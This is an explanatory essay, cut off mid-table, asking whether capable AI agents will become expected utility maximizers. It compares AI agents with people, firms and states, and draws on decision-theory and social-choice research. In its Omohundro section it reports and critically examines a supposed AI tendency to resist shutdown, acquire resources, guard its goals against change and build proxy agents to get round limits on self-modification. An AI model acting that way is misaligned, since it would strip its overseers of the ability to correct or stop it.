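# Why people and institutions have not handed control to utility maximizers, and what this suggests about AI agents

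## What does the comparison with people and institutions claim?

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into its modern form in the 1940s, is the standard account in economics and much of philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Some writers on artificial intelligence have used it to predict that a sufficiently capable AI agent with conflicting goals will turn itself into an expected utility maximizer or build one to take its place. One objection compares such agents with people, firms and states, which are also capable, have conflicting goals and own powerful tools for optimization. They have not put an expected utility maximizer in charge of their affairs, and it is not obvious why AI agents should behave differently.

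### Utility functions, maximizers and successors

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome, then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

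where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes.

Suppose a traveller can take a train that reaches the airport in time on 90 per cent of days, or a taxi that does so on 98 per cent. She assigns a utility of 100 to catching the flight by train, 90 to catching it by taxi (because the taxi costs more) and 0 to missing it. The train has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the taxi 0.98 × 90 = 88.2, so she should take the train. Now suppose the probabilities stay the same, but missing the flight would be a disaster, which she rates at −200. The train's expected utility falls to 70 and the taxi's only to 84.2, so the change in her preferences is enough to make the taxi the better choice.

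An explicit maximizer is a system that has a written-down utility function and chooses the action it calculates to have the highest expected utility. Few travellers choose this way, but a traveller may still be coherent, which means that her preferences and beliefs fit together so that one can represent her as maximizing expected utility. Coherence depends on the pattern of an agent's choices, however the agent arrives at them.

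Two further terms describe how much control an agent gives up when it uses an optimizer. A tool is an optimizer used for a set task, whose output the user can reject. For example, a haulage firm runs a route planner every night, and the dispatcher can reject the plan in the morning. A successor is a system that an agent builds or turns itself into, and that then makes decisions in the agent's place. Everyone agrees that people use optimizing tools all the time. The dispute is about handing over control, which means letting a system's choices take effect across many matters with no practical way to overrule the system or take back control.

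### What incoherence can cost

The usual argument for coherence is that incoherent agents are vulnerable to losses. Suppose a collector owns painting A and has 100 dollars. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap the painting she has for one she prefers. A dealer owns B and C.

1. The dealer offers C in exchange for A and 1 dollar. She prefers C to A, so she accepts, and has 99 dollars left.
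2. The dealer offers B in exchange for C and 1 dollar. She prefers B to C, accepts, and has 98.
3. The dealer offers A in exchange for B and 1 dollar. She prefers A to B, accepts, and has 97.

She now has the painting she started with and 3 dollars less. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with and less money. After 33 rounds she has painting A and 1 dollar. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which would make U(A) greater than itself.

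The money pump works only if the collector judges each trade on its own, without noticing that she has already been through the same cycle of trades, and cares only about the paintings and the money. If she also enjoys haggling and thinks an afternoon of it is worth 3 dollars, she has lost nothing by her own standards.

Beliefs can expose an agent to the same kind of loss. Someone might believe that there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. They will then pay 60 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if it does not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

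### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, based a prediction about AI on losses of this kind. He was working on self-improving software at his own company, Self-Aware Systems, and argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, summarizes the reasoning. It starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish some goal, and proceeds as follows.

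1. *The system models itself.* A change to its own software that makes it learn faster will benefit it for the whole of its future. A change that accidentally shifts its goals will do harm for just as long, judged by the goals it has now. It therefore has reason to understand itself in detail before it alters anything.
2. *It clarifies its goals.* Programmers may have left the goals implicit, buried somewhere in an algorithm. The system can foresee that its later versions will modify themselves too, and they will serve its present goals reliably only if it has made those goals clear.
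3. *It writes them as a utility function.* Realistic systems have several goals. A robot that is to play both chess and checkers has to weigh one against the other whenever it acts, and a utility function supplies the weights.
4. *It removes its irrationalities.* A system with circular preferences, or with beliefs that a bookmaker can exploit, loses resources and gets nothing for them by its own values. It has an incentive to repair every such flaw, and an agent with no such flaws behaves as an expected-utility maximizer.
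5. *It protects the function.* A book-loving agent whose goals someone has tampered with might start burning books, so the system will guard its utility function against change.

Omohundro allowed for a few odd cases in which a system would alter its own utility function. For example, an agent might add a taste for costly retaliation and show it to rivals to deter them. He did not think designers could simply forbid self-modification, because a system with a built-in aversion to changing its own code might build "proxy agents" to do the computations it could not do itself. A proxy that later made the system's decisions would be a successor in the sense given above, so the argument also covers agents that build maximizers without becoming maximizers themselves.

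The argument ends with the worrying consequences. A robot that maximizes the number of chess games it wins will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to acquire more energy and hardware, because these are useful for almost any goal.

The mathematics supports only part of this argument. The theorem in Omohundro (2007), *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, is that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. This result about coherence does not imply that the agent contains an explicit utility function, or that an agent with vulnerabilities will remove them. The first conclusion relies on the further claim that implicit goals would not survive repeated self-modification, which the LessWrong post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* specifically questions. The second depends on how many resources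 the repair takes, and Omohundro conceded that an agent has an incentive to make it only if it "is not too expensive in terms of resources".

### His answer to the human case

Omohundro found it ironic that economists call their rational agent *Homo economicus*, since it describes human behaviour badly, and he expected it to describe AI systems much better. To explain the difference, he described a male bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and kept coming back for a month. The bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. If they had, the males that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring, and the flaw would have disappeared.

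On this account, evolution makes animals rational only in situations that actually occur. Markets work similarly, because a trader who spots someone's circular preferences can take that person's money, and the losses push the person towards consistency. Both pressures act only on flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. A self-improving system will look for every possible vulnerability in itself, including those no rival has found, and so will become much more coherent than evolution or markets have made people.

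This is a better explanation of how people came to be incoherent than of why they remain so, though it is a good explanation of the former. People can also look for flaws that nobody is exploiting yet, and the large research literature on human irrationality, which Omohundro mentions, is partly the result of that search. People cannot rewrite their brains, but his argument does not need an agent that can rewrite itself, because an agent blocked from doing so may build something else to act for it, and people can build things. So the human case remains an open question even if one accepts everything he says about evolution.

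He treated institutions differently, using American corporations, with their mandate to maximize profit, as analogues of the AI systems he feared. He also remarked that irrationality in a collective agent often comes from conflict between parts that are each locally rational, which differs from the picture of a corporation as a single-minded maximizer.

### People as a test of the thesis

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013) state the objection explicitly in *AI prediction case study 5*. They divide Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They regard the weak claim as nearly certain, and test the strong claim by using humans as potential counterexamples. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, as some philosophers had argued, and if the drives arise in agents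 with almost any motivation, then humans should show the drives too.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that humans mostly do not maximize expected utility. The closest example is perhaps a financial trader, who tries to maximize expected money, but only at work. People do not often try to become more rational. Some avoid it on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who thought that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. Others give up cognitive ability for pleasure, and many reject high-powered careers. Omohundro cited human self-improvement to support his argument, so Armstrong and colleagues think it fair to count people with no interest in it as evidence against him. They conclude that the strong claim rests on a hidden assumption that either generic superintelligent AIs would have different motivations from a significant part of humanity, or ordinary humans raised to superintelligence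 would develop the drives. They find this assumption potentially plausible but see no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper. They add that an agent might have grounds for refusing to become a maximizer.

Several commenters on the post objected to its examples. They argued that Omohundro never said people maximize expected dollars, and that someone who turns down a lucrative career may care more about other things. They also argued that trading rationality for pleasure does not refute him, because he treats rationality as a means to an end. One commenter compared the objection to saying that people cannot be earning money to buy what they want, because they keep spending it on trips to Tahiti. Another pointed out that people have short working lives and discount the future heavily, so a long education in rationality may be worthwhile for an AI but not for them. One reader conceded the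 career example but still thought that trading cognition for pleasure was fair evidence that people do not much value being rational.

The commenters are right about these examples, because a utility function can accommodate any taste, including one for leisure or drink. But Armstrong and colleagues note that any sequence of decisions can be explained as maximizing some utility function, if the function may be as complicated as one likes. A thesis that fits every possible human life can't be used to predict anything about AI. For people to count as counterexamples, then, the evidence has to show that they are inconsistent in the way the collector is, losing by their own standards, and not just that they have unusual values.

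### The dilemma of 2022

In 2022, readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, extended the comparison to institutions. They asked why anyone should expect an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a utility maximizer. (Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, uses "AGI" for systems that can do creative, scientific, economic, political and military cognitive work roughly as well as humans.) Humans are among the most intelligent things in existence and do not fit the description of a utility maximizer very well. Organizations such as the United States government or the United Nations have even more computing power and seem to fit it no better.

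One participant answered that an AGI that was not a maximizer would make more progress towards its goals, whatever they were, by becoming one. The participant made exceptions for an AGI that had a goal of not being a maximizer or of not modifying itself, or that expected other powerful agents to treat it better if it stayed as it was. The reply was that if people and organizations would also make more progress by becoming maximizers, someone has to explain why they have not done it, and if they would not, someone has to explain why an AGI would.

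The discussion then turned to what becoming a maximizer would mean for a country. One participant suggested that it could only mean a single person imposing his will on everybody else, and that North Korea, which comes closer to this than most states, does not obviously do better at reaching its goals. The reply was that it does rather well if the goal is to keep the Kim family in power. Both remarks are fair, and together they show that the dilemma is ambiguous, because whether a state would gain by becoming a maximizer depends on whose goals count as the state's.

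Other participants took the first horn and offered reasons why people and organizations have not changed. People cannot inspect or modify themselves well enough, and a highly capable AI eventually could. The preferences of a group may not even be transitive, meaning that a group can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Nor does an organization simply add up the intelligence of its members, who give it only part of their attention and communicate slowly and with many errors. If these reasons are the right ones, the restraint of people and institutions is a poor guide to AI. ("Restraint" here means only the fact that they have not handed over control to an explicit maximizer. It does not imply that they chose this.)

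### The comparison as an argument

Put together from these exchanges, the comparison comes to this:

1. People, firms and states are incoherent, and they lose by it according to their own goals.
2. They have the means to put an explicit maximizer in charge that would serve those goals better.
3. They have not done so.
4. If agents lose by their incoherence, have the means to put a suitable maximizer in charge and still do not do it, then incoherence and capability are not enough to make an agent hand over control to a maximizer.
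5. AI agents will resemble people and institutions in whatever accounts for their restraint.
6. Therefore, the fact that an AI agent is capable and incoherent is not enough reason to expect that it will become an explicit maximizer or build one as its successor.

Premise 4 is close to a logical truth, so the argument's success depends on the other premises. The conclusion is modest and does not contradict the weak claim, since an AI could still become a maximizer even if no human institution ever does. It also does not rule out a designer building an explicit maximizer from the start, because such a system would not need to turn itself into one.

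Three competing explanations of the restraint raise doubts about different premises. The preference explanation is that people and institutions could hand over more control but do not want to. It supports the comparison most, because it accepts that they have the means. The comparison then depends mainly on premise 5, and on whether incoherent agents in general share this reluctance or it comes from something particular to humans, such as a liking for making their own decisions.

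According to the capability explanation, people and institutions would hand over control if they knew how to build a suitable maximizer. This contradicts premise 2. The lack of aeroplanes in 1800 doesn't show that people had no wish to fly. Similarly, if the capability explanation is correct, we can infer little from the lack of ruling maximizers about agents that do know how to build them.

According to the disagreement explanation, which applies to groups, the members cannot agree on what a maximizer should maximize, or cannot trust one another to keep the agreement. This qualifies premise 1, because each member may be coherent while the group is not, and "the group's own goals" may then refer to nothing definite. It could also undermine premise 5, since a single AI agent might have no members to reconcile, though one assembled from many parts with different goals might face much the same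 problem as a parliament. The explanation cannot account for why individual people have not handed over control of their own lives, unless one treats a person's conflicting desires as parties to a negotiation. For individuals, the choice is mostly between the preference and capability explanations, whereas for a firm or a state all three explanations could be true at once.

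## How inconsistent are people's choices, and what does it cost them?

Psychologists and economists have looked for inconsistency in people's choices since the 1950s. They find it almost wherever they look, including in ordinary food shopping, but it is much harder to establish how much this inconsistency harms people by their own standards.

### Choices that fit no utility function

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that has troubled expected utility theory ever since. Imagine drawing one ticket at random from 100 numbered tickets. Four options pay the following amounts, in millions of dollars (Allais used francs):

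| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because they would rather have a certain million than run a small risk of getting nothing. They also choose D over C, because a 10 per cent chance is almost as good as an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large. If U(0), U(1) and U(5) are the utilities of the three amounts, these choices require:

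- A over B: U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.89 U(1) + 0.01 U(0), so 0.11 U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0).
- D over C: 0.10 U(5) + 0.90 U(0) > 0.11 U(1) + 0.89 U(0), so 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0) > 0.11 U(1).

No set of utilities is consistent with both results. In the last column of the table, which covers tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so according to the theory those tickets should not affect either choice. Without that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

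In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported results from a version with smaller, imaginary sums. In the first choice 82 per cent of respondents chose the certain amount, in the second 83 per cent chose the larger prize, and 61 per cent did both.

It is debatable whether these people are making a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, gave the common answers when Allais put the problem to him, but on reflection he decided he had made an error and changed his second answer. Allais thought the answers were sensible and the theory was wrong. Someone who agrees with Allais and values certainty for its own sake has lost nothing just by choosing A and D.

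She may lose money if the lottery takes place in stages. Suppose she owns C, and the organizers will first announce whether her ticket is among the first 11. Before the announcement, she pays a dollar to swap C for D. If her ticket is among the 11, D now gives her a ten-in-eleven chance of 5 million, while C would give her a sure million. Since she likes certainty, she may pay another dollar to swap back. She then has C again but is 2 dollars poorer. She can avoid this by looking ahead and declining the first swap.

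### Preference reversals and a real money pump

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found an inconsistency that is easier to exploit. They offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. One bet might give a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar, an average payoff of 3.95 dollars. The other might give a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2 dollars, an average payoff of 3.94 dollars. Many people said they would rather play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called a preference reversal.

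A likely explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, but give the odds more weight when choosing between bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic reasoned that with unattractive bets people would start from the amount they could lose, and so price the bet with the large loss too low. They tested this on gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino and found reversals with both attractive and unattractive bets.

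In one interview, a participant preferred bet B to bet A but had priced B at 400 points and A at 550. When the experimenter pointed out the contradiction, the participant suggested that it might come from liking the sure thing, but thought it would not be right to lower the price of A. The experimenter then proposed a money pump. An exploiter could sell the participant A for 550 points, exchange it for B, which the participant preferred, and buy B back for 400, so the participant would lose 150 points each round.

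The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that such results came from the way psychologists ran their experiments, such as the lack of real incentives. In 1979 they reported an experiment that paid some participants based on their answers. The reversals were at least as common among these participants as among the others.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran a money pump on participants. When a participant's choices conflicted with the prices they had stated, the experimenters traded against them, so that the inconsistency cost them real money. The preference reversals subsided after only a few such trades.

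Other kinds of experience can have the same effect. In one experiment, people bid for the bets in a series of auctions. Reversals appeared in the first auction, but by the fifth most bids agreed with the bidders' choices. People who repeated the pricing task five times on their own did not show the same change. In a variant of Grether and Plott's design, watching a series of lotteries play out before making any decisions removed the reversals. So people do correct this inconsistency when they can see its consequences, by changing a price or refusing a trade.

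### Measuring the size of an inconsistency

These experiments use questions designed to expose inconsistency. To measure how inconsistent people are in general, economists record many choices by the same person at different prices and calculate how far those choices are from fitting any utility function.

Suppose a shopper buys only tea and biscuits. In the first month, tea costs 2 dollars a packet and biscuits cost 1 dollar, and she spends 20 dollars on 8 packets of tea and 4 of biscuits. In the second month, tea costs 1 dollar and biscuits cost 2 dollars, and she again spends 20 dollars, this time on 6 packets of tea and 7 of biscuits.

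| | Cost at first month's prices | Cost at second month's prices |
|---|---|---|
| First basket (8 tea, 4 biscuits) | 20 | 16 |
| Second basket (6 tea, 7 biscuits) | 19 | 20 |

In the first month she could have bought the second basket and kept a dollar, so she seems to prefer the first. In the second month she could have bought the first basket and kept 4 dollars, so she seems to prefer the second. If she always likes having more of something, no utility function fits both purchases. They violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which rules out any such cycle of preferences, however many baskets it includes. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases contains no such cycle, some utility function fits all of them.

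GARP tests only whether choices are consistent, so Afriat also devised an index of how serious the violations are. It allows for some waste. For a number e between 0 and 1, the shopper counts as preferring the basket she bought only if the alternative would have cost no more than e times what she spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e that remove the contradictions. In the example, the second basket would have cost 19/20 = 0.95 of her spending in the first month, so when e is just below 0.95 that comparison no longer counts and the cycle breaks. Her index is 0.95, which means her choices are consistent if we allow for 5 per cent waste.

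A second measure is the amount of money someone could extract from her. A dealer could buy the first basket for 16 dollars at the second month's prices and sell it to her for 20 at the first month's. He could also buy the second basket for 19 and sell it to her for 20. His profit is 5 dollars on her total spending of 40, or 12.5 per cent. This is more than the 5 per cent from Afriat's index because it adds both gaps, while Afriat's index depends only on the smaller one. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of a money pump, which correspond to two notions of utility maximization, and explains in what senses the amount extracted is a useful measure of how far a consumer departs from each.

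### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied Afriat's index to the choices of 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, usually at an unequal rate, so that adding one point to one account might mean giving up two in the other. The computer then selected one account at random, with equal chances, and the participant received only the points in that account. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 rounds and paid the participant 25 euro cents for each point received in it.

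The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a participant's contradictions. Students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version with 50 decisions. Within the Dutch panel, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than young people.

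Even a perfect score would not show that someone maximizes expected utility. GARP requires only that some utility function fits the choices, and a person who gives Allais's answers could pass. So would someone who always puts every point in the first account, even when the second is cheaper. Both accounts are equally likely to pay, so choosing the more expensive one is a mistake whatever the person's attitude to risk. When Choi and colleagues also tested for mistakes of this kind, the average score fell to 0.733.

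They then compared the scores with household wealth. When the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation, family structure and similar factors. The main estimate, 18 per cent, comes from 517 households. Also adjusting for income in earlier years hardly changed the relationship, so past income probably does not explain it.

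This is only a correlation. Conscientious people might concentrate better on 25 similar questions and also save more, and people with money to manage get practice in dividing it between assets. The estimate is also fairly imprecise. When Choi and colleagues used wealth itself instead of its logarithm, which allowed them to include households in debt, the relationship was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Even if poor decision-making reduces wealth, it may do so through ordinary mistakes, like paying too much interest on a loan, which have little to do with circular preferences.

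### Inconsistency at the supermarket

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) looked for inconsistency outside the laboratory. They used checkout records of food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern US city from June 1991 to June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for cycles like the one in the tea and biscuits example.

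Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP at least once. A dealer could extract about 6 per cent of a household's food spending, or $12.80 of the average monthly food bill of $213. For most households, the typical violation was below 10 per cent. These figures cover only cycles of two, three or four periods, because 26 periods contain more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, too many to check. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that computing the average or median over all violations is impractical for large datasets.

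Some of these violations may not be inconsistencies. A household may have had guests one month or stopped liking a brand of cereal, and treating different package sizes as one product can create contradictions that were not in the original choices. The recorded prices also contain errors, mostly because shoppers used coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether errors as large as typical coupon discounts could account for the violations, and could not reject this explanation for any of them. They acknowledge that the test is biased towards this result, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected the explanation in only about 5 per cent of cases.

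Echenique and colleagues also simulated households that divided their spending between products at random, and on average only three or four of the 494 violated GARP. Real households therefore look far less consistent than random ones, which is hard to believe. They conclude that random choice is a poor standard of irrationality, because it can come very close to rational behaviour. Counting how many people violate GARP is also a poor way to measure how irrational they are.

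### Does market experience remove the anomalies?

If losses push people towards consistency, experienced traders should be more consistent than other people. Much of the evidence concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it. Suppose an experimenter randomly gives half of a group mugs and the other half chocolate bars, and 70 per cent of people prefer mugs. Then 30 per cent of those with mugs and 70 per cent of those with chocolate should want to swap, which is half of the whole group. The expected share is the same however popular mugs are, but in practice far fewer people trade.

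In 2003 the economist John List reported an experiment of this type with sports memorabilia and found no such reluctance among the most experienced dealers. A later experiment with mugs and chocolate bars gave similar results, even though the participants' experience was in trading sports cards. But only people who made about eleven or more trades a month were less reluctant.

*Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2011) found that market experience alone can remove the anomaly. The experiment gave people this experience to address the possibility that those who do not mind parting with their possessions are more likely to become dealers.

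It is less clear what traders learn from experience. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish uncertainty about which object one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjecture that uncertainty about trading matters more. In their experiment, people who had to exchange what they owned several times afterwards traded as often as standard theory predicts. On this view, experienced traders have become comfortable with trading, but their preferences may be no more coherent than before.

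Experience can evidently remove some biases but leave others. In another study by List, professional card dealers showed a "more is less" effect, in which people offer less for a set of good cards when a few inferior ones are added. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that arbitrary numbers still influenced people's valuations even in repeated markets.

### How large are the losses?

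The figures of 12 and 6 per cent don't measure money that people actually lose. The Dutch figure of 12 per cent is the amount of waste one has to allow for in a game where no round could pay more than 25 euros, so it is at most about 3 euros. The supermarket figure of 6 per cent is the profit of a dealer whom Echenique and colleagues describe as fictional. To earn it, he would have to know what each household was going to buy at each set of prices, obtain the goods at the other month's prices and persuade the household to buy from him. Nobody does this, so the households lose nothing to a money pump, although they may still be choosing worse baskets than they could.

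The losses could be much larger in decisions about saving and borrowing. For a household with 93,000 euros, the median in the Dutch data, the 18 per cent difference is nearly 17,000 euros. It is not known how much of that difference, if any, inconsistency causes. But people also get little feedback on these decisions. Participants in an auction experiment see their mistakes within minutes, while someone who saves too little at 40 may not notice until 65, when it is too late to try again.

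People are therefore inconsistent, as the comparison requires, but the evidence that this costs them much is weak. They tend to fix an inconsistency when it loses them money quickly, visibly and repeatedly, and they usually change only the habit that caused the loss. They are therefore under some pressure to stop making particular mistakes, but much less to become fully coherent. This fits Omohundro's account of markets but does not test his prediction about self-improving systems. It also leaves open whether small losses would justify the effort of searching for every flaw. The participants whom Chu and Chu exploited could protect themselves with much less effort, by changing the price they put on a bet.

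## Why do firms and states lack a single utility function?

People are somewhat inconsistent, and firms and states have a further source of inconsistency because their members have different goals and beliefs. A group can make choices that fit no utility function even if every member is perfectly coherent.

### How consistent members make an inconsistent group

Suppose three directors must choose one of three sites for their firm, and rank them as follows.

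| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | A | B | C |
| Director 2 | B | C | A |
| Director 3 | C | A | B |

If the three directors vote on the sites in pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses the same three rankings to show that a group can lack a best option even when each member has one. The board has no best site because, whichever site it considers, a majority prefers another.

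If the firm owns site A, a dealer could use the board as a money pump. A majority will pay a small fee to swap A for C, then another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, so the firm ends up with the site it started with and has paid three fees. Each director votes for two of the three swaps, and each votes consistently.

Cycles also give power to whoever sets the agenda. If the board votes first between two sites and then between the winner and the third, the third site always wins.

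In large elections, such cycles seem to be very rare. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* covers 253 electoral polls in 59 countries and finds no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) analyses a more varied collection that also treats sports results and city rankings as elections. In 86 per cent of these, one option beats every other, and in another 8 per cent at least one option beats or ties with every other. In the remaining 6 per cent or so, every option loses to another, which implies a cycle. Among city rankings, that share is about 35 per cent.

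Majority cycles may be rare partly because voters often see the options along a single line, such as left to right, and prefer those closer to their own position. When voters do this, majority voting produces no cycles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, experiments that recorded people's preferences before and after group discussion are consistent with the idea that discussion brings preferences closer to this pattern.

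But polls about parties and candidates do not test decisions about how to divide money, which take up much of a government's time. Suppose three departments vote on how to share a budget and each cares only about its own share. In any division, at least one department receives something, and the other two can vote to take some of it and split it between them. Every division therefore loses to another, and majority voting never settles on one. Real governments pass budgets because they have rules about who may make proposals and when voting stops. These rules produce a decision without giving the group a consistent preference.

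### The discursive dilemma

Groups can also make inconsistent judgments. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) begins with a three-judge court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
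| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly, but majorities hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. The court can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the two premises and inferring the conclusion, in which case he loses, or by voting only on the conclusion, in which case he wins.

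In a second, more extreme case, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim has a two-to-one majority. If the company's decision follows these majority views, it will buy the device even though all three workers oppose the purchase.

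List and Pettit prove that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee consistent collective judgments if it accepts any consistent views from the members, treats the members equally and treats every proposition in the same way. A group therefore has to choose between following its members on each question and being consistent overall.

The questions can arise months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. In September a majority may reject the spending cut, although the two earlier votes seem to require it. Firms and states decide most things one at a time, often with different people deciding, so they can easily accumulate conflicting commitments.

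### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn the members' rankings into a satisfactory group ranking. He set five conditions.

1. The rule works for any consistent rankings the members might have.
2. It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a member whose preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
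5. The group's preference between two options depends only on how the members rank those two, and a third option makes no difference to it.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting on pairs satisfies every condition except the second. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes work that treats the theorem as a generalization of Condorcet's discovery. On this reading, any rule that respects unanimity, has no dictator and considers each pair separately will produce a cycle for some set of rankings.

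The theorem shows that a group can't choose a rule in advance that meets Arrow's other conditions and is sure to give a coherent ranking, whatever its members turn out to want. A particular group can still have a coherent ranking if its members agree, as a board's might, or if one person decides, as in a firm with a single owner, who is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Many familiar voting systems violate the fifth condition. In the Borda count, voters give options points by rank, and the option with the most points wins. This always produces a ranking, but voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In a fifteen-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter, who prefers x to z but likes a third option best, can reverse the result by moving x to the top of her ballot and z to the bottom. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite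 proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting under any rule that accepts all rankings, always picks one winner from at least three possible winners and has no dictator. Members who had to tell a common maximizer what they wanted would have a similar reason to misreport it.

### What would a coherent group need?

Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. If a group knows its members' full utility functions, it can do more. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that the members and the group all maximize expected utility, that everyone assigns the same probabilities, and that the group respects any preference its members share unanimously. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility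 functions:

U(group) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where each w is the weight of one member.

The theorem does not supply the weights. Suppose Anna and Ben run a firm together and must choose one of three projects.

| | Anna's utility | Ben's utility | Sum with equal weights | Sum with Anna's weight doubled | Sum with Ben's weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
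| Project B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 16 |
| Project C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Equal weights favour project B, doubling Anna's weight favours A, and doubling Ben's favours C. Anna and Ben will therefore disagree about the weights for the same reason they disagree about the projects. If the weights are to govern thousands of later decisions, they have more to gain from a compromise, but a bad one would also do them more harm.

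"Equal weights" is unclear because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of Anna's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but makes her count ten times as much in the sum. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Even if it does make sense, the group must agree on a scale as well as on the weights.

The agreement has to include everyone who could block the maximizer or take back control from it. In a firm, a majority of the shareholders might be enough. In a state, the list could include the legislature, the courts, the army and much of the public. A founder or a conqueror could choose the weights alone, but the group would then be subject to a function it had not agreed to.

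### Groups that disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a group's members share the same beliefs, which is seldom true of a board or a parliament. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) showed that if members differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, then, under some technical conditions, the group can maximize expected utility and respect its members' unanimous preferences only by adopting the preferences of one member. If the group must also prefer an option that some members favour and none opposes, even adopting one member's preferences does not meet the requirements.

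*Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions* reports a similar result, that under a weak unanimity requirement the only coherent compromises between two people are the preferences of one or the other. Comparing their utilities does not avoid this result, although it could avoid Arrow's.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates the difficulty with two gentlemen considering a duel. Both rate not fighting at 0.

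| | Utility if the first wins | Utility if the second wins | Probability that the first wins | Expected utility of the duel |
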